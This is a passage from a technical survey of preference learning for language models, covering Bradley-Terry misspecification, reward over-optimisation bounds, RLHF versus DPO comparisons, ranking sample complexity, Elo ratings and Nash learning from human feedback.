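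Distributional preference learning needs no extra labels, but it cannot recover information that the comparisons lack. If every pair splits evenly, any distribution of scores fits equally well as long as every response has the same one. The method would therefore not distinguish the indifferent population from the divided one.

Mixture models estimate a separate set of scores for each type of annotator. Raheja and Pochhi mention a version of DPO based on expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each annotator's type and refitting the model for each type. The developer has to record which comparisons came from the same person, or collect rankings. If two equally common types prefer the same response with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it takes about 65 such comparisons to assign a person to the right type with 95% confidence. A type that makes up 10% of annotators supplies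 10% of the comparisons, so estimating its scores as precisely as those of a single pooled model takes about ten times as much data in total.

A third approach changes how much each comparison counts. Dong and colleagues cite Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), who prove that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss can guarantee Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Pareto optimality means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the reward ranks it higher. Pairwise majority consistency means that if the majority preferences form a ranking, the reward follows that ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda order satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency.

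In the example with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95, response 2 comes first when all comparisons have equal weight. Counting comparisons between responses 1 and 2 more than four times as heavily as the others puts response 1 first, in agreement with the majority. Such weighting could help with near-copies, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a weakness of the Borda order. Response 3 might be a slightly worse copy of response 2 that raises response 2's rank by losing to it.

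Reweighting needs no new labels if the developer already knows which pairs to emphasise. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate the majority preference on each pair, which may again require hundreds of judges when the vote is close. Weights chosen to follow majorities also cannot help the 40% who favour response 2 by 8 units, because the majority prefers response 1. With only one pair, changing its weight has no effect on the best-fitting reward anyway.

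## From a wrong reward to a worse policy

A reward model with a small average error can still produce a bad policy. The average covers the comparisons in the dataset, but training moves the policy towards the responses the reward model scores highest. These may include responses that annotators rarely compared, whose scores the data barely constrain. In reward over-optimisation, the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls.

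### Reward error, coverage and policy loss

Suppose a true reward r* exists, and training finds the exact best policy π̂ for the fitted reward r̂. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward. The policy loss is how far π̂ falls short of π* on the RLHF objective, the average true reward minus the KL penalty. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, bound it by the reward errors e = r̂ − r*:

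policy loss ≤ (average of e under π̂) − (average of e under π*).

This is because π̂ scores at least as high as π* on the fitted reward. Its true reward can therefore be lower than that of π* by at most the amount that errors in the fitted reward raise π̂'s score relative to π*'s.

The errors under π̂ may be much larger than the errors in the dataset. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure the difference between the two distributions with a coverage coefficient,

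C(π) = average of π/π_ref under π.

It is 1 for the reference model itself. It is 1,000 for a policy that always gives a response that the reference model gives once in 1,000 times, so a higher number means poorer coverage. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under π is at most the square root of C(π) times the mean squared error under π_ref. Therefore

policy loss ≤ [√C(π̂) + √C(π*)] × √(mean squared error under π_ref).

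Suppose a reference model gives ordinary answers 99.9% of the time and one odd answer 0.1% of the time. Ordinary answers have a true score of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The odd answer has a true score of −1, but the reward model scores it 3. The mean squared error is only 0.001 × 4², or 0.016.

| β | Share of odd answers after training | C(π̂) | Policy loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
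| 1 | 2% | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 83 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 915 | 2.89 | 3.95 |

On new comparisons between the reference model's answers, this reward model has an excess loss of 0.003, and its accuracy is less than 0.1 percentage points below the best possible. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and every score can vary freely, enough data will correct the odd answer's score. But only about 20 of every 10,000 comparisons compare that answer with an ordinary one.

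A wrong choice model can cause a similar failure that more data does not correct. Suppose people prefer response 1 to 2 with probability 0.90, response 2 to 3 with probability 0.90, and response 1 to 3 with probability 0.80. Perhaps response 2 contains a mistake that people notice only when they see response 1 beside it. The reference model gives response 3 with probability 0.98 and the other two with probability 0.01 each. Nearly all comparisons between different responses then involve response 3, and response 2 beats response 3 more often than response 1 does. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward predicts that response 2 beats response 1 with probability 0.67, but the true probability is 0.10. The excess loss is only 0.00015, because 2 comparisons in 10,000 compare response 1 with response 2. With β = 0.2, the trained policy gives response 2 with probability 0.97.

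This policy is still a big improvement on the reference model, whose usual response loses to response 2 nine times in ten. The best-fitting scores here rise with the win rate against the reference model, so shifting towards higher scores cannot lower that win rate. The error is in which of the rare responses training makes common.

If no score is wrong by more than ε, the first inequality limits the policy loss to 2ε, whatever the coverage. Under the same condition, *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models* (2025) limits how poorly the trained policy can cover the best one. The average of π*/π̂ under π* is at most exp(2ε/β). For β = 0.1, this bound is about 7 when ε is 0.1, but about 22,000 when ε is 0.5. Both guarantees need a limit on the largest error, which a low average loss on comparisons does not provide.

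### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model as a common way to limit over-optimisation. But the coverage coefficient can be large even when the KL divergence is small. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, calculate that the ratio π/π_ref for a response can be as large as exp(KL/π). For example, if a policy gave 10% of its probability to a response that the reference model produces once in 220,000 samples, the KL divergence would be only about 0.9, but the coverage coefficient would be about 2,200.

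Huang and colleagues therefore change one line of DPO to add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which in its usual form equals the coverage coefficient minus one. The amount of data their method needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas standard methods may need data that cover every policy they could choose. This guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. For general preferences, they prove that no method can achieve a guarantee of this kind.

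Another proposal adds a loss term that rewards imitation of known good answers. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves that this approach limits the policy loss under partial coverage if the reward class contains the true reward. Huang and colleagues object that the proofs for this approach need a convexity condition that language models do not meet, and show that the guarantee can fail without it.

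### Sensitivity to the assumed human model

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons, and researchers in that field have directly studied how much a wrong model of people distorts the result. They usually assume Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inferred reward far more than irrational behaviour did when the algorithm knew the type of irrationality.

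Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. The pessimistic result applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any dataset and assumed model of human behaviour, they construct a demonstrator who behaves arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. This demonstrator differs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, so Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

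Their optimistic result requires strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action curves downward by at least some amount c as the reward parameters change. In that case,

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour.

Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound on the error in the reward. The theorem also assumes that the data identify a unique reward. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity. In their experiments, which used small grid worlds and a lunar-landing game and included real human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the reward.

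A similar argument works for comparisons and linear rewards. Let δ be the true reward's excess loss under the Bradley-Terry model, and let μ be the smallest curvature of the average logistic loss in any direction. Because the best-fitting weights have at least as low a loss as the true weights, the squared distance between them is at most 2δ/μ. Poor coverage makes μ small. If a feature differs by one unit in 1% of comparisons and not at all in the rest, μ is at most 0.0025. An excess loss of only 0.01 then allows a squared error of 8 in the weights.

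*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the human model don't change the policy's decisions. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality still infers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But it ranks all policies correctly only if the model is wrong about nothing except the temperature, which controls how noisy the choices are. Similarly, a reward model fitted to comparisons can identify the best response but rank policies wrongly. For example, if three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, alternating between the best and worst is exactly as good on average as always giving the middle one. Fitted scores of 5, 1 and 0 keep the order of the responses but make alternating look much better.

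Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount rate, the rate at which people value later rewards less, need not give nearly correct results. They had presumed in 2022 that it would. They use a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when both rank all policies the same way. If the discount rate or the assumed effects of actions are even slightly wrong, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated. A wrong temperature still does no harm. The discount rate matters for agents with many steps, but not when a whole response counts as one action.

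Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The same can happen with comparisons. If 50.1% of people prefer response 1 to response 2, a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses the preference. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the scale of the reward, so it is large when a preference is reversed, even if the score gap is tiny. They criticise Hong and colleagues for using the ordinary squared distance, under which two tiny rewards can be very close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Which measure is better depends on why choices are nearly even. A reversal does little harm if people care little about the difference between the responses, but it may be serious if they care a great deal and struggle to see the difference.

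### RLHF and DPO when a model class is too small

Most theory on RLHF and DPO assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward and policy classes are large enough. A smaller group of studies keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption but allows the reward class or the policy class to be too small. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO in this setting, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They again measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

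| Class that is too small | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither | both methods find the best policy |
| Policy class only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, sometimes better |
| Reward class only | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF may not |
| Both, and both allow the same rewards | the methods tie |
| Both, and one allows more rewards | either method may win |

When only the policy class is too small, RLHF can learn the true reward and then find the best policy available. DPO's scores are the policy's log-ratios, so restricting the policy also restricts the reward. When only the reward class is too small, DPO avoids the faulty reward model. When both classes allow the same rewards, online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the policy as it trains, can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO. Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The results matched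 when they restricted only one class. When they restricted both, they found a gap, which they attribute to a very weak reward model.

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how badly DPO can fail when the policy class is too small. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, with equal probabilities and an average reward of 2. Raising the probability of response 1 relative to response 3 requires a higher θ, which lowers the probability of response 2, the best response.

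People follow Bradley-Terry exactly in this example, but no value of θ reproduces their true preferences, so DPO's result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The table shows the results for β = 1 and unlimited data.

| Training | Probability of response 2 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, almost all between 1 and 2 | 51% | 2.20 |
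| DPO, almost all between 2 and 3 | 87% | 2.75 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 48% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 66% | 2.42 |

In the first row, DPO makes the best response the least likely and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. In the third row, DPO gets more reward than RLHF but moves the policy further from the reference model than is optimal under the KL penalty.

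Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the reference model to cover every policy in the class, while RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence. RLHF samples from the policy during training and can penalise unfamiliar responses directly, whereas DPO trains only on the responses in the dataset. Gopalan and colleagues' example shows that even full coverage is not sufficient, since its reference model gives every response a probability of one third.

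Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each response's score during training. A penalty keeps these numbers close to changes in the reward that don't alter the RLHF policy. Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO answered 39% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27% with ordinary DPO and 25% before this training. AuxDPO still models preferences as differences between scores, so it can't represent cyclic preferences.

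*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, an earlier comparison by Nika and colleagues, covers linear rewards and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation. If the true reward is not linear, their bound for RLHF includes a constant error that more data does not remove. Their bound for DPO can avoid this error if β is suitable and the policy class still contains the best penalised policy. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for a reward class that is too small.

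### Sparse rewards and finite data

RLHF can also need fewer comparisons than DPO when both classes are large enough. Shi and colleagues study responses of two tokens, where only k of d features of the first token affect the reward. A reward model can use this sparsity to learn from fewer comparisons. DPO has to learn how good each first token is given what the reference model is likely to write next, and this dependence on the reference model can make all d features matter.

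With n comparisons, DPO's squared error is at least of order d/n. An exhaustive search for the relevant features reduces the reward model's error to about (k log d)/n, but usually takes too much computation. A practical method that penalises large weights achieves √((k log d)/n). Ignoring constants, with d = 4,096, k = 10 and 10,000 comparisons, these rates are 0.41 for DPO, 0.008 for exhaustive search and 0.09 for the practical method. The practical method's rate shrinks more slowly than d/n, so its proven advantage over DPO disappears above roughly 200,000 comparisons. Separate reward learning also did better in experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons.

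### When the two methods are equivalent

Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) that the two methods pursue the same objective only if the best RLHF policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. A poor reference model can violate this condition. Suppose it favours the rejected response by 100 to 1, the true score gap is 1 and β is 0.5. RLHF multiplies the odds of the preferred response by exp(2), about 7.4, so the best policy still favours the rejected response by about 14 to 1.

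But with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, DPO multiplies the odds by the same factor and reaches the same policy. This follows from Yang and colleagues' equations, so their condition is better understood as a warning about the objective both methods share. They also argue that DPO's gradients shrink during training, which could leave a real policy stuck favouring rejected responses. Their alternative adds a constraint that pushes the policy to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones.

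If the choice model is wrong, switching between RLHF and DPO doesn't help. When the reward and policy classes are unrestricted, both methods fit the same scores to the same comparisons and arrive at the same policy. In the example where response 2 hides a mistake, DPO would also give response 2 with 97% probability. New comparisons from that policy would favour response 1, so a second round of training could correct the error. In a Condorcet cycle, each round could instead move the policy to the next response in the cycle.

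### Contested preferences and validation accuracy

Optimisation can turn divided opinion into a nearly uniform policy. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95, 55% of people prefer response 1 to response 2, but the best-fitting reward scores response 2 about 0.44 higher. If the reference model produces both equally often, RLHF with β = 0.1 produces response 2 about 80 times as often as response 1. If these were an assistant's answers to a contested moral question, most users would get the one that the majority likes less.

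Validation accuracy would give little warning. If the three pairs are equally common, this reward model predicts 65.0% of choices correctly, and the best possible accuracy is 68.3%. A developer with one label per pair does not know the best possible accuracy, so they could attribute all of the model's errors to disagreement among people. If only 1% of comparisons are between response 1 and response 2, the model falls 0.1 percentage points short of the best possible, far less than the sampling error of about 0.9 points in a test set of 10,000.

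Shi and colleagues propose judging a reward model by how accurately it estimates the score gaps between responses from the policy trained on it. The true scores of real responses are unknown, but a developer can collect new comparisons between the trained policy's responses. In the example with the hidden mistake, about 540 in 10,000 comparisons would be between responses 1 and 2, up from 2 in 10,000. People would choose response 1 in about 90% of them, while the reward model predicts 33%. The check works here because annotators notice the mistake when they see the two responses together. If they prefer a confident error even when they see both responses, the new comparisons will match the reward model's predictions, and the developer will need evidence other than preferences to find the error.

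## What it costs to assume less

A developer who doubts the Bradley-Terry model can make a weaker assumption, but each comparison then gives less information about other pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, the developer can estimate how often people prefer response 1 to response 3 from votes comparing 1 with 2 and 2 with 3. Without any assumption, the developer needs votes comparing 1 with 3 directly.

Suppose a developer has 100 responses to one prompt, which form 4,950 pairs, and most preferences are fairly even. The developer needs 100 votes on each pair, or 495,000 votes, to estimate every preference probability with a typical error of 5 percentage points without assuming a model. The Bradley-Terry model has only 99 free scores, so if it is correct, about 9,900 votes spread evenly over the pairs are enough. Estimating only each response's Borda score, which is its average probability of beating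 the other responses, to the same precision takes about 5,000 votes on random pairs. This also requires no model, and each vote counts towards the scores of both responses.

### The cost of each assumption

Most theory on this question lets the algorithm choose each pair after seeing the earlier results. It also allows a tolerance ε, as *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) does. A response is near-best if no other response beats it with probability above 1/2 + ε. A ranking is near-correct if it never places a response above another that beats it with probability above 1/2 + ε. The table shows how the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of responses, n, at a fixed accuracy. For estimates of the pairwise probabilities, accuracy means the average squared error over all pairs.

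| Assumption | Near-best response | Near-correct ranking | All pairwise probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | n | n log n | n |
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | n | n log n | n, up to log factors |
| Strong transitivity | n | n² | n, up to log factors |
| Moderate transitivity | n | n² | n² |
| Weak transitivity | n² | n² | n² |
| None, judged by Borda score | n | n log n | n² |

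The triangle inequality limits how much stronger preferences can be between responses that are further apart in the ranking. If responses 1, 2 and 3 are in order, p₁₃ can exceed 1/2 by at most the sum of the amounts by which p₁₂ and p₂₃ exceed it. Bradley-Terry satisfies this inequality. The earlier ordered example, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75, also satisfies it but violates Bradley-Terry, so responses can still be ranked with few comparisons when preferences don't fit the model.

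*The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) proved that finding the best response can take on the order of n² comparisons under weak transitivity, and gave a linear algorithm for moderate transitivity. The results for strong transitivity alone and for Borda scores come from *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, 2017). Ranking can't get easier under the still weaker conditions, and comparing every pair often enough always works, so those entries are also n², apart from log factors. The last column follows from results by Shah and colleagues.

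For n = 100, n log n is about 460 and n² is 10,000, so dropping the triangle inequality could make ranking take about 20 times as many comparisons. These figures are growth rates that omit constant factors, so they don't give the actual number of comparisons needed. *Maxing, Ranking and Preference Learning*, a dissertation that collects several of these results, gives the number of comparisons needed to find a near-best response under strong transitivity and the triangle inequality as (n/ε²) log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is about 120,000, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

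### Why the results do not conflict

Under strong transitivity, the number of comparisons needed for ranking grows quadratically with the number of responses, but estimating the probabilities takes almost as few comparisons as under Bradley-Terry. Suppose 100 responses are nearly tied, with A slightly the best and Z slightly the worst, except that A beats Z 90% of the time. These preferences satisfy strong transitivity but not the triangle inequality. With ε = 0.1, a near-correct ranking must put A above Z. Comparing other pairs gives no useful information about this, so the algorithm has to search the 4,950 pairs to find A and Z. But any response except Z is near-best, predicting 1/2 for every pair gives a typical error of only 0.6 percentage points, and A's Borda score is 0.504, barely different from the others.

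When the goal is to find the best response, clear losses can be just as hard to find under weak transitivity. Suppose each response beats the next one down 90% of the time but is nearly tied with all those further down. Every response except the top one then has exactly one opponent that clearly beats it, so only the top response is near-best. Finding those opponents requires searching a large share of the pairs. Moderate transitivity rules out this pattern. If response 1 beats response 2 and response 2 beats response 3, each 90% of the time, then response 1 must beat response 3 at least 90% of the time, so a poor response loses clearly to many others.

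Moderate transitivity still helps little in estimating probabilities. If the 100 responses form a better half and a worse half, with ties inside each half, the 2,500 probabilities between the halves can take any values from 1/2 to 1, independently of one another. The developer then has to estimate each one separately. Under strong transitivity, these probabilities constrain one another, because a higher-ranked response must do at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent.

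That structure is hard to exploit quickly. Shah and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per pair of n responses, the best possible average squared error is about 1/n up to log factors, the same rate as for Bradley-Terry. Their method searches over all possible orders, of which there are about 10¹⁵⁸ for 100 responses. A faster method, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of results, guarantees an average squared error of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants and logs, typical errors for 100 responses are 10 percentage points with the slow method and 32 with the fast one. The fast method can still beat a wrong model. In simulations where the better item always won with probability 0.90, the fast method's error kept falling as items were added, while the error of a fitted Thurstone model levelled off.

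Assuming Bradley-Terry gains little when the goal is to rank responses by Borda score. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) gives a ranking algorithm that chooses pairs adaptively and assumes nothing about the preference probabilities. Even when the data follow Bradley-Terry or Thurstone, an algorithm that uses this fact can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. Under either model, each response still needs enough comparisons of its own to separate it from its neighbours. The Bradley-Terry model cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 50 in the opening calculation because the goal there was to estimate 4,950 separate probabilities.

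### A claimed jump from n log n to n²

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), makes a far stronger claim about misspecification. Let Δ be the smallest score gap between two items, and γ the largest difference between a true preference probability and the Bradley-Terry prediction. The task is to recover the complete order of n items' hidden scores from comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, with a guarantee that holds for the worst preferences within γ of the model. Guo states that any γ above zero makes the required number of comparisons jump from order n log n/Δ² to order n²/γ².

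The formula n²/γ² cannot be right for small γ, because it quadruples the number of comparisons when γ halves. The number needed in the worst case can't rise as γ shrinks. Preferences within 0.01 of a Bradley-Terry model are also within 0.02 of it, so a method that handles every case at 0.02 also handles every case at 0.01. Guo recommends about 15,000 comparisons for one application with γ = 0.08. By the same formula, γ = 0.04 would require about 60,000.

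The proof has several gaps. In the main text, an informative comparison carries at most about 4Δ²/γ² units of information, a fraction 4/n of comparisons are informative, and the whole ranking requires about n log 2 units. Solving for the number of comparisons gives a bound of order n²γ²/Δ², not n²/γ². That bound vanishes as γ goes to zero, so it shows no jump. The fraction 4/n is also wrong here, because it counts the comparisons that help with one pair of neighbours, while the n log 2 units cover all the pairs.

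The longer proof in the appendix changes the target to finding the top item. It derives log n/(4γ²) and then equates this with n²/γ², citing Δ = 1/n, although Δ does not appear in the expression. It also keeps the n log n rate for γ below Δ/n, which contradicts the claim about any γ above zero.

A tiny violation has only a mild effect when items are ranked by counting wins. Guo's example has 500 items and Δ = 0.008, which puts the supposed jump at γ = 0.000016. At that point the formulas go from about 49 million comparisons to 10¹⁵, ignoring constants. If the scores are evenly spaced, neighbouring items differ in Borda score by at least 0.00096, and changing every probability by 0.000016 changes that difference by at most 0.000032. Ranking by wins therefore still gives the right order and needs at most about 7% more comparisons.

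The number of comparisons needed does grow quadratically with the number of responses when the violation is about as large as the difference between neighbours. Suppose 100 responses have a true order, and the better of any two wins 60% of the time, however far apart they are. Two neighbours then have the same chance of beating any other response, so only comparing them directly can show which is better, and random sampling rarely pairs them. Getting every pair right by majority vote, with 95% confidence, takes up to 2.8 million comparisons.

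Even here, the number of comparisons grows as n² only when pairs are sampled at random. A developer who can choose the pairs can use merge sort, which needs at most 573 pairs and reaches the same confidence with about 268,000 comparisons. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) studies this adaptive problem under weak transitivity with no ties. Under weak transitivity, ranking takes many comparisons when some preferences are nearly even, as in the chain of hidden losses, and far fewer when every majority is clear.

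In Guo's simulations with 100 items, the number of comparisons needed rose from 1,847 at γ = 0 to 15,329 at γ = 0.01. With 500 items, it rose from 19,412 to 387,241. At γ = 0.01, going from 100 to 500 items multiplied the requirement by about 25, which is consistent with n² growth. But Guo acknowledges that such measurements can't test whether the requirement jumps at γ = 0. The data come from DPO training, so they show only how many comparisons that method needed.

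### When the wrong model is good enough

A developer rarely needs exact probabilities. In the earlier example, with 100 responses and a target typical error of 5 points, if the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model misses the true probabilities by 2 points, the estimation error must be slightly smaller than before because squared errors add. That takes about 11,800 comparisons instead of 9,900, while estimating each pair separately would still take 495,000. If the target is 1 point, however, no number of comparisons makes the Bradley-Terry model accurate enough.

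Choosing between the Bradley-Terry model and a separate estimate for each pair involves a trade-off between bias, the error of the best-fitting model, and variance, the error from limited data. If the Bradley-Terry model's typical bias is b, separate estimates become more accurate only when each pair has more than about 0.25/b² votes. That is 25 votes for a bias of 10 percentage points and 625 for a bias of 2 percentage points.

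*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) presents a model of intermediate flexibility, which describes each item by a short vector instead of one score and so can represent cycles. With eight numbers per response, a model of 100 responses has at most 800 free parameters. If such a model is correct, reaching a 5-point error takes roughly 80,000 comparisons.

### Elo ratings in real games

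Elo ratings, which chess players use, offer a large practical test of this trade-off. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by the same amount, which is larger when the result was less expected. Each update is one step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry logistic loss. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) studies Elo on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and users' votes between chatbots on Chatbot Arena.

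They tested whether fixed Bradley-Terry scores could explain the results. They fitted ratings to a random half of the games, then added them as extra predictors to a Bradley-Terry model of the other half. If the model were correct, the extra predictors would improve the fit only by chance. The test rejected the model on six datasets. For Chatbot Arena and the card game Hearthstone, it did so only after they switched to predictors that could represent cycles. A rejection does not measure the size of the violation, since a test on millions of games can detect a small one. It also does not prove that preferences are cyclic, because changes in players' skills over time could cause a rejection too.

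Tang and colleagues then had several systems predict each game before seeing its result. The table shows each system's average logistic loss on five of the datasets. Always guessing 50% would give a loss of 0.6931. The vector model uses eight numbers per player. The last column is for a system that predicts from each pair's past win rate, pulled towards 50% when the pair has played few games.

| Data | Players | Games per pair | Elo | Vector model | Pair win rates |
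|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 0.002 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 0.007 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Renju (a board game) | 5,013 | 0.01 | 0.6039 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 181 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone decks | 27 | 178 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Elo is clearly better when most pairs have never met. In chess and Go, the vector model narrowly beat plain Elo, but TrueSkill, which gives each player one score and a measure of uncertainty, beat both.

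Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the total loss into the loss the best fixed parameters would have had in hindsight and the extra loss incurred while learning, called regret. A richer model has a lower hindsight loss but usually more regret. With N players and T games, Elo's average regret per game is at most of order √(N/T), whether or not Bradley-Terry holds and even if skills change. The vector model has no such guarantee because its loss function is not convex. In simulations with transitive preferences that violated Bradley-Terry, Elo predicted better than richer models when each player had few games, but richer models could predict better when each player had many.

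Having plenty of data does not guarantee that a richer model will predict better. Chatbot Arena and Hearthstone have almost the same number of games per pair, but the richer model improved predictions only on Hearthstone. On Chatbot Arena, the best fixed vector model was hardly better than the best fixed scores, so there was little bias to remove.

### Responses that appear only once

In most preference datasets, each response appears in only one comparison, so neither Elo nor a table of win rates could learn anything useful. A reward model uses one network for all responses, so its number of parameters does not grow with the number of responses. A network that can represent cyclic preferences may be hardly larger than one that outputs a score. The Elo results therefore support the general claim that a biased model can predict better when data are sparse, but not the specific claim that reward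 models will predict better than networks that allow cycles.

But the richer network has to learn more from the same data. These data contain no closed loops, so the network can detect a cycle only by treating responses from different comparisons as similar. If it groups the responses badly, it may mistake noise for a cycle. The extra flexibility is more useful if the developer collects repeated votes on every pair within small sets of responses.

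Sparse data also make predictions more dependent on the choice model. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that if the model is correct, all the scores become accurate as the number of responses n grows, provided the chance of comparing any pair is somewhat above log n/n. For 100 responses, that threshold is about 5% of pairs. The error in a score gap depends on how well the comparisons link the two responses. If the only connection is a chain of ten equally well-measured links, the estimated gap has ten times the variance it would have with one direct link. If Bradley-Terry is wrong, bias can also build up along the chain, and more votes on the same links will not reduce it.

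Tang and colleagues give an example with five players whose true preferences satisfy strong transitivity. Player 2 beats player 3 with probability 0.60, but the two never meet and are linked only through players 4 and 5. The fitted scores match the win probabilities for all four pairs that do play, yet they give player 3 about a 98% chance of beating player 2. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the intervals for the two players' scores were far apart and in the wrong order. A developer choosing between a simple and a richer model should also test both on pairs that the training data link only indirectly.

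## Learning pairwise preferences without a reward

A developer can avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption by not giving responses scores. The developer first trains a preference model, a network that reads the prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that people prefer the first response. The developer then finds a policy that no other policy beats on average. Munos and colleagues call this approach Nash learning from human feedback.

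With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a preference model learns the true probability for every pair that annotators compare, however rarely they compare it. In the earlier Condorcet cycle with probabilities of 2/3, it therefore learns the correct probability even for a rarely compared pair, which a reward model gets wrong. Rare pairs still take more data to learn. If only 100 of 10,000 comparisons are between two particular responses, the estimate for that pair has a typical error of about 5 percentage points.

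### A policy that no rival beats

Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a person prefers a response sampled from policy π to one sampled from policy π′. The second step looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

This is a game in which two players each choose a policy and the more popular response wins. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that some policy wins at least half the time against every rival. This Nash policy is also called a von Neumann winner or, in voting theory, a maximal lottery.

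In the 2/3 cycle, the Nash policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time. Against a rival that always gives response 1, it ties when it gives response 1, wins with probability 1/3 when it gives response 2 and wins with probability 2/3 when it gives response 3. The average is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 against the other two responses. No other policy averages 1/2 against all three. For example, a policy that always gives response 1 loses two-thirds of the time to one that always gives response 3.

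If one response beats every other by a majority, the Nash policy always gives that response. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95, that is response 1, although the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward ranks response 2 first when all pairs are equally common. Removing response 3 would not change the Nash policy.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin) cites a result from voting theory that only maximal lotteries satisfy two consistency conditions. The first is roughly that if two groups of voters separately arrive at the same lottery, merging the groups must not change it. The second is roughly that adding near-copies of one option must not change the other options' chances of being chosen. The Borda order fails the second condition.

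In practice, developers add a KL penalty for both players. The Nash policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref × exp(win rate against the Nash policy itself / β).

This is the RLHF solution with a win rate in place of the reward. In the example with the majority winner, suppose the reference model gives all three responses equal probability. With β = 0.1, the policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 54%, 41% and 5%. With β = 0.01, the probability of response 1 is 99%.

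Munos and colleagues argue that Nash policies suit divided populations better than policies that maximise a fitted reward. They take three groups of people whose pooled preferences form the 2/3 cycle and make one group slightly smaller. The reward-maximising policy then always gives the same response, while the Nash policy stays close to an equal mixture. A KL penalty weakens this contrast, because it also stops an RLHF policy from changing sharply in response to a tiny reward difference. But if the scores are equal, RLHF keeps the reference model's response probabilities. If those are 80% for response 1 and 10% for each of the others, a rival that always gives response 3 would beat the RLHF policy 62% of the time.

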